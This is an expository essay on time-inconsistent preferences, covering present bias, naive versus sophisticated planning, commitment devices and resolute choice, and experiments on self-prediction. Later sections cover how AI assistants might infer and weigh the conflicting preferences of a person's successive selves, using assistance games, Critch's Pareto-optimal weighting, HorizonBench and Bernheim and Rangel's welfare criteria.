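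If he is naive, he tries the drug intending to stop, and ends up addicted, the outcome he originally ranked last. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that his later self won't stop, so he can't have his first choice. He can only choose between abstinence and addiction, so he abstains. He would try the drug if someone could guarantee that he would get only one dose. The possibility of addiction therefore changes what he does even though he never becomes addicted, and anyone who saw him refuse the drug might wrongly conclude that he didn't want to try it.

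Unlike Hammond's addict, real users are not certain how they will change. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, note that a sizable share of the population experiments with drugs but only a small share of those people become addicted. A sophisticated chooser should consider the chance of addiction. If trying and stopping is worth 10 to him, abstaining 8 and addiction 0, he should try the drug if that chance is below one in five. A naive person might make the same choice without considering the risk. Bernheim and Rangel also report that users check into rehabilitation centres or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. These people evidently foresee their later cravings, even if only after some experience.

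Foresight can also lead a person into addiction. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that someone who is sure he will give in eventually may decide he might as well start now, like the sophisticate who settles for the mediocre film. A naive smoker, by contrast, can put off quitting for years because he always expects to quit tomorrow.

Backward induction requires only the ranking that each self will have when it chooses. It therefore works equally well whether a ranking changes because the person's values change or because an option gets nearer, but it can't distinguish between the two cases. Parfit's young nobleman could treat his later conservatism exactly as the potential addict treats his later craving, as a fact about someone who will obstruct his plans.

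### Does an equilibrium exist, and is it the only one?

Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that "the best plan among those she will follow" may not exist. Suppose a man is deciding how much cash to leave at home for his evening self. He would rather leave more, in case he needs a taxi, but his evening self will go to the casino if there is more than £50 and will be indifferent at exactly £50. If his evening self would stay at home when indifferent, the man should leave £50. If his evening self would go to the casino when indifferent, the man has no best choice, because whatever amount below £50 he leaves, a slightly larger amount still below £50 would be better (assuming he can leave fractions of a penny).

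We could solve the problem by assuming that an indifferent self always does what an earlier self wants, but with three or more selves, two earlier ones may want different things. Steven Goldman proved in 1980 that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions if the number of selves is finite. If the number of options at each date is also finite, backward induction always finds an equilibrium, and Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that it is unique except for ties. O'Donoghue and Rabin break the ties by assuming that people act when indifferent.

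Without a last date, backward induction has no starting point, and several equilibria may exist. Suppose a woman needs to see a dentist who is open every day, indefinitely. The visit causes her 5 units of discomfort on the day she goes, and each day of delay adds 2 units to the pain she will suffer afterwards. Her β is ½. If she expects to go in *k* days, waiting counts as half of 5 + 2*k*. That is 3.5 for one day, 4.5 for two and 5.5 for three, compared with 5 for going today, so she will wait one or two days but not three. In one equilibrium, her selves are disposed to go on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, so she goes on day 1. In another, they are disposed to go on days 2, 5, 8 and so on, so she goes on day 2. In a third, she goes on day 3. Every self predicts the others correctly in all three equilibria, and her preferences don't determine which one occurs.

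A deadline would determine when she goes, but rather arbitrarily. By backward induction, she would go on day 3 if she had to go by day 30, but on day 1 if she had to go by day 31. In 2003, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a more extreme version in a model of saving with no final date. The model had infinitely many equilibria, in which the same person ended up with different levels of wealth. A self may preserve her savings only because she expects her successors to do the same, and the opposite expectation can be just as correct.

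Continuous time brings another difficulty, because there is no next moment and a self who controls a single instant can change almost nothing. Mathematicians therefore let each self depart from the plan for a short interval, and ask what happens as the interval shrinks to zero. Possamaï and Rossato (2025) review the resulting definitions in *Variance strikes back*. In a *weak* equilibrium, the gain from a departure, divided by the length of the departure, is not positive in the limit. A self may still have a reason to depart, just as a point where a curve is flat may not be the top or even close to it. In a *strong* equilibrium, no short enough departure brings a gain, but some problems have no strong equilibrium. Rapsch (2025) shows in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* that, for games defined by paths of action through time, the usual theory works only if the dates are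 essentially *well-ordered*, which means that every set of dates has a first member. Ordinary continuous time doesn't meet this condition, so Rapsch develops a looser kind of game for it.

Recent work also covers sources of inconsistency besides impatience. Shefrin (2025) points out that people make contingency plans about the risks they will accept, and then change their minds as events unfold. An investor who likes a high expected return but dislikes variance has this problem. Part of the variance she faces today comes from not knowing how well the next year will go. Once that year is over, that part is gone, and she may no longer want the precautions she planned. Possamaï and Rossato study many such investors, each of whom must be in equilibrium with her own later selves and with the other investors. They prove that, as the number of players in a symmetric game grows, these equilibria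 approach the equilibrium of a simpler game with a continuum of players, provided the simpler game has only one.

Closer to Hammond's addict is Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, whose agent's preferences depend on the situation he is in. At time *t* and in state *x*, he judges a course of action α by

J(t, x, α) = E[ ∫ f(s, x, X_s, α_s) ds + ξ(x, X_T) ],

where the integral runs from *t* to the final date *T*. X_s is the state he will be in at time *s*, f is the reward along the way and ξ is the reward at the end. The present state *x* appears inside both rewards, as it would for someone who judges every future income by comparison with what she earns now. When her income changes, so does her standard. An agent of this kind influences his later states, and through them the standards by which he will later judge. Earlier general methods mostly checked whether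 a proposed solution was an equilibrium, if it was smooth enough. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo derive equations that characterise the equilibrium without requiring that smoothness. Their solution follows a whole family of values, one for each standard the agent might hold, and selects the one that matches his state at each moment. They also show that discounting at a changing rate is a special case, in which the relevant state is the time on the clock.

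The model assumes that the agent knows exactly how each state will change his standard, but Aneri knows only that police officers tend to value conformity more over time.

### Keeping to a plan

A sophisticated chooser without a commitment device can do only what every later self will independently agree to. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that this concedes too much. A *resolute* chooser settles on a plan and carries it out because she settled on it, even at points where she would have chosen differently without a plan. The person with the cinema ticket would resolve to wait for the best film, and Hammond's potential addict would try the drug once and stop.

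McClennen argued that a resolute person avoids the drawbacks of both commitment devices and consistent planning. Commitment devices cost money and remove options that may turn out to be useful, and consistent planning can end with the mediocre film. He also thought that the later self has a stake in the arrangement. The week-3 self still has a ticket only because two earlier selves chose not to use it, on the understanding that she would wait too.

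But the week-3 self already has the ticket. She values the great film at 8 and waiting at 6.5, and waiting cannot change what her earlier selves did. If she waits, either she has come to value keeping to her plan, which changes the numbers, or she is choosing what she ranks lower. McClennen favoured a version of the first answer, in which a rational agent lets a plan she had good reason to adopt shape her preferences about carrying it out. That is plausible for the film-goer, who will be glad in week 4 that she waited. It is much less plausible for the addict if the drug has changed his values and, like the nobleman who has abandoned socialism, he no longer sees the point of his plan. An earlier self who relies on resoluteness therefore needs to predict whether it will survive the change, which is the kind of prediction the sophisticated chooser was already making.

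### How well people foresee their later selves

Foresight and even present bias are hard to measure from ordinary behaviour. Abbring and colleagues show that choices between now and later depend mostly on the product of β and δ, so data on such choices can determine the product quite precisely while leaving the separate values uncertain. They recommend looking for preference reversals or people who restrict their own options.

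Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published a study in 2006 in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 current and former clients, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28 per cent) opened it. After a year, average savings among clients assigned the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested a present bias were more likely to open the account.

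Such results seem to show sophistication, since a naif would see no reason to restrict his future choices. But Gul and Pesendorfer can explain a taste for restrictions without any conflict between selves, and later experiments suggest that some people accept restrictions for no clear reason. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that could only cost them money, through penalties for exercising too little. About half of those who accepted one also accepted a contract that penalised them for exercising too *much*. It is hard to think of a forecast that would justify both. When the researchers made people more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although the simplest theory predicts that it should rise. In another Philippine study, Anett John (2020) let savers choose their own penalty for missing a regular deposit, and 55 per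 cent of those who took the contract defaulted on it. Those savers knew that they had a problem, but seem to have misjudged how large a penalty they needed.

Experiments with tedious work measure the bias more directly. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) asked students at Berkeley to divide tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students chose once in advance and again on the first date, when they gave that date about 9 per cent fewer tasks. They showed almost no such reversal in a companion experiment with money, perhaps because people can borrow or save instead of spending a payment when they receive it. When the researchers offered to make the advance decision more binding, 59 per cent accepted if it was free, but hardly any would pay 25 cents.

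Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) measured the forecasts as well. Their participants chose how many tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived, with a bonus for accuracy. Their choices implied a β of about 0.83, but their predictions implied a β̂ close to 1, so on average they hardly anticipated the bias. A person like that would behave much like the naif with the report to write.

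Later work supports the bias but suggests that its size varies. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same standard method, in which people divide money or work between dates. The average β was about 0.95 to 0.97, with a stronger bias for work than for money, and they found signs that researchers had over-reported present bias. Naivety may also fade with practice. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann (2022) had participants predict and then do tedious work on two dates. Participants were naive before the first date, but afterwards they revised their predictions about as much as the evidence warranted, even if the second task was different. O'Donoghue and Rabin had suspected that people would be bad at learning from experience in this way, since someone can know that she always underestimates how long projects take and still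 underestimate the current one. However, the participants received prompt and clear feedback, which people seldom get about their diets or pensions.

Unlike these experiments, a series of studies by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) tested whether people foresee changes in their *values*. Of the more than 19,000 participants, some reported how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the recollections of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion". In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their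 current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

Comparing predictions with memories has two weaknesses. First, the memories may be wrong. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could check them against a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the remembered changes were about the right size. They had no such check for values. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the second weakness, which is that people may not know which way they will change. Suppose everyone's regard for tradition will move by one point, and is equally likely to rise or fall. The best prediction for each person is no change, yet everybody will change by a point. The predictions will then look too small although nobody has made a mistake. The concert prices are less open to this objection, because a person who is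 unsure what she will like in ten years should pay less for the ticket. But the payments were hypothetical, and a band that someone has already outgrown may differ in other ways from one she might outgrow later.

Follow-up studies have given mixed results. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese participants, partly because the Americans took a more negative view of their past. Harris and Busseri (2019) surveyed the same people about life satisfaction in three waves and found no such illusion. Participants expected their satisfaction to rise considerably, but on average it hardly changed. People who overestimate how much their satisfaction will improve might still underestimate how much their values will change. None of these studies tested this directly by recording people's values, asking them to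 predict their values in ten years, and measuring those values again after ten years.

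## An AI assistant with successive selves as its principals

In the examples so far, we knew what each self preferred and worked out what it would do, but an assistant has to infer what a person wants from what she does.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The standard method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that people mostly choose what is best for them. An algorithm searches for the utility function that best explains their choices and treats any exceptions as random errors. But some errors follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day while wishing she could quit, the algorithm will infer that she values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore includes false beliefs and time inconsistency in its model of the person.

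Their agent walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. A meal *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures how steeply the agent discounts. Like present bias, this *hyperbolic* discounting makes near rewards tempting. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power α × EU, where EU is the action's expected utility. It moves at random when α is zero and almost always takes the best action when α is very large. To evaluate a step, the agent must predict its own later steps. A naive agent predicts them using delays counted from now, while a sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero at each later step, as its later self will.

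A simplified example shows how naive and sophisticated agents can behave differently. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, a café meal is worth 15 and going hungry is worth 0. One doughnut shop is two steps from the start. In the other direction, a direct route reaches the café in six steps but passes a second doughnut shop after four. A roundabout route takes seven steps and passes no doughnut shop. At the start, the meal counts as 15/7 by the direct route, slightly more than the nearer doughnut's 6/3, so a naive walker sets out for the café. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as only 15/3, so she stops there. A sophisticated walker foresees this and rules out the direct route. The meal counts as only 15/8 by the roundabout route, so she goes to the nearer doughnut shop.

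Assuming that nobody errs at random and that everyone prefers a shorter walk when all else is equal, an observer could draw these conclusions about the value of the café meal:

| Path taken | No discounting | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearer doughnut shop | below 6 | below 14 | below 16 |
| Towards the café, stopping at the second doughnut shop | never happens | 14 to 18 | never happens |
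| To the café by the roundabout route | never happens | never happens | 16 to 18 |
| To the café by the direct route | above 6 | above 18 | above 18 |

Someone who walks straight to the nearest doughnut may therefore value the café meal much more than the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work back from an agent's path to its preferences. They start with a range of possible agents that differ in their utilities, beliefs, discounting, foresight and α, and raise the probability of those most likely to have taken the observed path. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency implied that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could explain the detour only as an error.

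People who saw the same three trips were about as divided, with 54 per cent inferring a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this may not be a real majority. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had previously favoured the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the agent's path. Without this background, people were more likely to suggest that the agent had a false belief or liked one shop better, and the model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency. The model's inferences about simple cases roughly match people's, but the experiments can't show that either are right, because the fictional agents had no real preferences to check against.

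More data wouldn't remove all the ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of planning. For example, a person might want the opposite of what she gets and always choose the worst way to pursue it. They also showed that favouring simpler explanations doesn't reliably pick out the right one. An assistant therefore needs some assumptions about how people plan that it can't get from behaviour alone.

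A person may also change her behaviour because she is getting better at pursuing the same goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the goal of someone still learning how to reach it. The paper proves that particular inference methods will work under some assumptions about how she improves, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

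Evans and colleagues also give the agent a single utility function throughout, so its selves disagree only because some meals are nearer than others. In the model, the undiscounted values are the agent's real preferences. This favours the self who plans from a distance, which many people would accept in the case of doughnuts. But the model, like Gul and Pesendorfer's, can't represent a change of values such as the nobleman's.

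### An assistant with several principals

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff depends on, so she benefits from showing the robot what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about her own payoff, so she may gain by misleading the robot.

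Suppose two housemates each set the thermostat for a week, and a robot then keeps the house at the average of the two settings. If one sets it to 18 degrees and the other wants 21, the other should set it to 24 to bring the average to 21. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration against a widely used family of learning algorithms, which match the average features of all the demonstrations.

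A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s limits how much a better rule can help. A rule is *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that every straightforward rule lets one person choose, allows only two outcomes, or uses a lottery to pick between rules like these.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this result by making the demonstrations directly affect people's payoffs. In their model, a person's total payoff is *w* times the payoff from her own work, plus the payoff from what the robot does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than *M*, they prove that honesty is everyone's best strategy when *w* is greater than *M*. Suppose each person makes a single choice. A false demonstration then loses her at least one unit of payoff from her work, which counts *w* times, while the robot can add at most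 *M* in return. Smaller values of *w* also help. When three people vote on three options, a person can benefit from misleading the robot under a third of the possible utility functions if *w* is 0, but under only a ninth if *w* is 1. To mislead the robot, the housemate who wants 21 degrees would have to live at 24 for a week, and might decide against it.

Even honest demonstrations reveal only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would ever choose it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, proves that this problem can persist. A robot that observes for a while and then settles on one action can serve a single, perfectly rational person without loss, but with several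 people its losses may keep growing for as long as it runs.

### When the principals are one person's selves

The principals in both versions are separate people, not one person's successive selves. In the earlier version, they can operate the robot one after another, but they all remain to enjoy the result. Applying the game to Alice therefore requires some steps that Fickinger and colleagues don't take.

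The order in which the selves speak matters a great deal. Suppose the earlier Alice wants one burger a month and the later Alice wants nine, and her assistant averages their requests. The earlier Alice asks for none. The later Alice knows this, so she asks for eighteen and gets nine. The last self to speak always gets her way if she can exaggerate without limit. But if the earlier Alice can order the assistant to ignore later requests, she gets her one burger a month. In both cases the outcome depends on who can speak last or have later requests ignored, not on how much each self cares.

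Gibbard's theorem seems to apply here too, since it requires only several parties whose preferences could take any form. If so, one way to make honesty safe for every self would be to put one self in charge, but the selves disagree about which one that should be. But real selves may be less strategic than the theorem allows for. The later Alice may have some sympathy for what she used to want, and a self who doesn't know her preferences will change has no reason to mislead anyone.

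A self should be fairly unlikely to fake its everyday choices, because eating a salad to mislead the assistant still means eating the salad. Present bias makes such faking even less likely. Alice's meals are therefore good evidence of what she wants at mealtimes, but they reveal much less about the self who made the plan. What that self gives up to protect the plan, like the extra step in the sophisticated walker's detour, is better evidence of her preferences. An assistant that learned only from what Alice ate would usually side with the self who was eating.

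Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future has more reason to mislead an assistant. If the assistant were learning how to manage the young nobleman's future estate, the nobleman might accept years of inconvenience to make it think he was more committed to socialism than he was.

### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

The principals may also disagree about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two people should give a machine that acts for both of them when their beliefs differ as well as their utilities. He assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

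In his example, a robot is about to divide a cake between its two owners. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If they agree to split the cake, each gets a half worth 20. They could instead agree that the first owner gets the whole cake if it looks red and the second gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

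A machine that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities wouldn't carry out this agreement. With equal weights, it would split the cake whatever colour it saw, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch proves that, in general, a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that her beliefs gave to the machine's observations. Here the weights start equal and become 0.9 and 0.1 if the cake looks red. Giving the whole cake to the first owner then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Over time, the machine gives more weight to the *interests* of whoever predicts its observations better. If the two people have the same beliefs, their weights never change.

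Critch briefly suggests that one person might contain a mixture of such outlooks. As the evidence favoured one outlook over the others, she might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question. He doesn't apply the theorem to successive selves, but we can apply it to Alice. Suppose the earlier Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her new diet will make her feel better by spring, and the later Alice thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. If they start with equal weights, the weights become 8 to 3 in favour of the earlier Alice if she does feel better, and 7 to 2 in favour of the later Alice if she doesn't.

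This would be a strange way to settle their dispute. The cake's owners agree to the bet in advance because each expects to win, but Alice's selves never meet to agree on anything. They are also less likely than two strangers to disagree in the way the theorem requires. The later Alice usually remembers what the earlier one knew and has learned more since. If the earlier Alice could see the new evidence, she would probably change her mind too, and they would have nothing to bet on. The later Alice can also influence the result, since she decides whether to stick to the diet. If she secretly eats burgers until spring, she may make her own prediction come true and gain more influence over the assistant's decisions as a reward.

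A more basic objection is that predicting well doesn't entitle someone to more weight. The later Alice may know more about nutrition, but that gives her no greater right to decide how much a long life matters. When people choose to bet, their agreement justifies the shift in weight. Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality doesn't determine the initial weights either, because a policy that ignores one of the two people entirely can also be Pareto optimal.

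### Detecting that a preference has changed

Before an assistant can weigh Alice's selves against each other, it needs to recognise when one has replaced another. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

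On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. This range doesn't measure the rate of moral change, because it includes people who gave different answers within a single session. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the trend was weak. This suggests that some people's way of deciding had shifted at least a little.

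These shifts made people harder to predict. The researchers compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. In three of four comparisons, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

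The choices alone couldn't show why people changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired and wanted a shortcut. An assistant should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. The study also covered only days or weeks, and its participants were members of the public judging invented patients, so it offers little guidance on how values change over years.

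*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice a change over a longer period. It uses language models to simulate 360 users and generate about six months of conversation for each. Sometimes a life event changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event at the time but doesn't state the new preference. For example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The model being tested must later choose which of five replies suits her best, and one of them reflects her old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59 per cent of them about preferences that have changed.

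The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores could be this low because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. When models made mistakes, they chose the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly among the wrong answers. Models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences were consistent across models but small, so most of the errors must have other causes.

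A smaller test gives clearer evidence of a failure to update. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. But when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference, the scores rose to 49 and 69 per cent, 22 and 11 points higher than with the relevant conversations alone. The models already had all the evidence but often didn't infer the change from it.

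Li and colleagues also tested whether people could infer the new preference. For 60 of the questions, they gave three people the old preference, the user's account of the event and five possible preferences. The majority chose the intended answer 87 per cent of the time. However, language models had invented the event, the change and the intended answer, so the test may partly measure agreement about what people *typically* want after a promotion or a divorce. Real users may differ, and a chief executive, for example, might still enjoy Socratic discussion.

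To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new that they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This estimate leaves out events that people postponed or cancelled, so it doesn't show how many ratings would have moved without the event, though the kidney study suggests that some would have.

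An assistant can therefore keep serving a preference that the person has outgrown, as the models in HorizonBench often did, or mistake a tired or careless answer for a new preference. Making it quicker to update would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### Whether the newer preference should prevail

An assistant that detects a change still has to decide whose preference to follow. HorizonBench is designed to count the newer preference as correct, which is reasonable for most of its questions. The chief executive used to like Socratic discussion, but her earlier self would hardly object to her getting direct advice now. As with the lemon sorbet, she has probably always wanted conversations that suit her.

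Under the same rule, the assistant would order the burger for Alice. It might correctly detect that she now cares less about her health, but it would still be disregarding her earlier instruction. We could not infer from even a perfect benchmark score whether it should do so.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination. They suggest the answer depends on whether the change is legitimate, for example whether it came from reflection rather than fatigue. That test would let an assistant disregard careless answers, but it wouldn't resolve the nobleman's case, because he may have become a conservative after decades of careful thought and his younger self would still object.

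Asking the person is often the best way to detect a change in preferences, and the added sentence in HorizonBench shows how much a plain statement can help. But if the assistant asks Alice which of her preferences to follow, only the later Alice can answer.

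## When all the selves agree: Pareto comparisons

Alice's earlier and later selves disagree about what she should have for dinner, but both would rather pay less for the same meal, and neither wants it to arrive cold. An assistant that can't decide between the two selves can still avoid any option that both rank below another available one.

The *multi-self Pareto criterion* turns this into a rule. One course of action is better than another if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Economists say that the better course *Pareto-dominates* the other, and they call a course that no available alternative dominates a *Pareto optimum*. There are often several optima. (A stricter version requires every self to rank the better course higher. The two versions differ only when some self is indifferent.)

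The Pareto criterion needs no common scale of utility, because we only have to know which course each self ranks higher, not by how much. We don't have to decide how to count selves either. The woman choosing between a music school and a laboratory preferred music for thirty years and science for ten, but either preference is enough to prevent unanimity, however long she held it.

### The four-week examples again

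The film-goer described earlier has one ticket, a β of ½ and a choice of films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 over four Saturdays. She goes in week 1 if she is sophisticated and in week 3 if she is naive, while a time-consistent person waits until week 4.

We compare these outcomes by how each Saturday's self values them. A film counts in full for the self who sees it and half for any earlier self. Its value to later selves depends on how much they care about past pleasures. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, the first is for a self who ignores past films and the second is for one who counts them in full.

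| Self | Goes in week 1 (sophisticate) | Goes in week 3 (naif) | Goes in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | 0 or 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | 0 or 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 8 | 13 |

All four selves rank week 4 above week 1, however they regard the past. The week-1 self used the ticket anyway because she knew that her week-2 self would otherwise use it, and using it in week 2 was worth only 2.5 to her. Foresight also left the sophisticate with a worse outcome than the naif, who uses the ticket in week 3. Week 3 dominates week 1, although the week-4 self is indifferent between them if she ignores the past.

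Three selves prefer week 4 to week 3, but the week-3 self values the great film at 8 and waiting at 6.5. Neither outcome dominates the other, so both are Pareto optimal.

In the other example, the same person must miss one of these films to write a report. The numbers are now costs, so lower is better:

| Self | Writes in week 1 | Writes in week 2 (sophisticate) | Writes in week 4 (naif) |
|---|---|---|---|
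| Week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | 0 or 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 5 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 5 | 13 |

Foresight helps here because every self prefers writing the report in week 2, as the sophisticate does, to writing it in week 4, as the naif does. But we can't use the Pareto criterion to decide whether the sophisticate should have written it in week 1, as a time-consistent person would, because her week-1 self prefers to leave it for a week and her week-2 self would rather find it already done.

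How much the selves care about the past makes no difference in these examples, but it can matter a great deal in others. Suppose each self ignores the past, and consider a plan to spend nothing until the last year of life and then spend everything. Any change would leave less for the last self, who would object, so the plan is a Pareto optimum, even for someone with no present bias.

### Judging by choices instead of selves

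Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, make this point about the last year of life and propose a related criterion that doesn't assume a person has several selves. A person *unambiguously* chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available. They then treat x as better for her. Suppose a woman picks salad when she orders tomorrow's lunch and a burger when she orders today's, but at both times would take either over going hungry. The criterion ranks both meals above going hungry but doesn't rank one meal above the other.

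This verdict depends on treating the time of choice as part of the circumstances rather than part of the meal. One could instead say that "a burger chosen at noon" and "a burger chosen the day before" are different goods, in which case she has never contradicted herself. Bernheim and Rangel reply that her choices would then be useless to anyone deciding for her. A planner who must give her a red or a green car can ask which she would pick, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But he can't give her a burger that *she* chose at noon. To learn anything from her choices, he must treat the burger as the same good whenever she chooses it and accept that her choices conflict.

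The relation P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. If the person were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because she never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available. But she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* never ranks the person's choice below another available option, and that any criterion that added another pair to the ranking would do so in some situation.

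Bernheim and Rangel show that the strict versions of P* and the Pareto criterion coincide if the person could face every menu in every circumstance and has a consistent ranking in each. These conditions fit an experiment in which seeing an arbitrary number beforehand affects what people will pay for things. We can treat each number as bringing out a different self and look for options that all these selves prefer. They don't fit a person over time, because someone in week 3 can't choose which films to see in weeks 1 and 2.

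Every self ranks week 4 above week 1, but P* doesn't, because the sophisticate went in week 1 while she could still have kept her ticket for week 4. Bernheim and Rangel's general result implies that, for someone with a present bias, P* ranks very few outcomes above others. The best film is worth 13 in week 4 but only 6.5 to the week-3 self, who would swap it for any immediate treat worth slightly more than 6.5. The week-2 self would value that treat at about 3.25 and would give it up for any immediate treat worth slightly more. This second treat is worth about 1.6 to the week-1 self. A series of such temptations could therefore lead her from the best film to almost anything she valued above 1.6 at the start. P* can rank week 4 above only those outcomes worth less to her than that, which rules out the mediocre film, worth 3.

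Over long periods, the criterion can be almost uninformative. With a β of 0.95 and daily choices, this repeated discounting reduces a benefit a month away to about a fifth of its size, and one a year away to less than a hundred-millionth. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases P* may be useful for studying short-term procrastination but not retirement saving.

One can object that week 4 was never available to the sophisticate, because she had no way to make her later selves wait. Bernheim and Rangel count it as available because they regard the whole sequence as one person's choice made in stages. That is reasonable if she is a single agent, but it leaves out the obstacle that led her to go in week 1.

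They also consider a narrower version, which takes guidance only from choices that settle the whole plan at once. Week 4 then beats week 1, because only the week-1 self can choose between them and she would pick week 4. Weeks 3 and 4 still conflict. For the report, though, the narrower version's result depends, strangely, on when we start recording her choices. If we start in week 1, writing in week 2 beats writing in week 1, because only the week-1 self can choose between them and she prefers week 2. If we also include a choice she could have made in February, when she would have preferred week 1, neither wins.

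The first self has so much influence because nobody can observe what later selves would choose about the past. Bernheim and Rangel call a plan *robustly* optimal if it remains a Pareto optimum whatever later selves feel about earlier periods. They prove that the narrower version selects exactly these plans. If a person has an ordinary budget and can shift spending smoothly between periods, the only such plan is the one the first self likes best.

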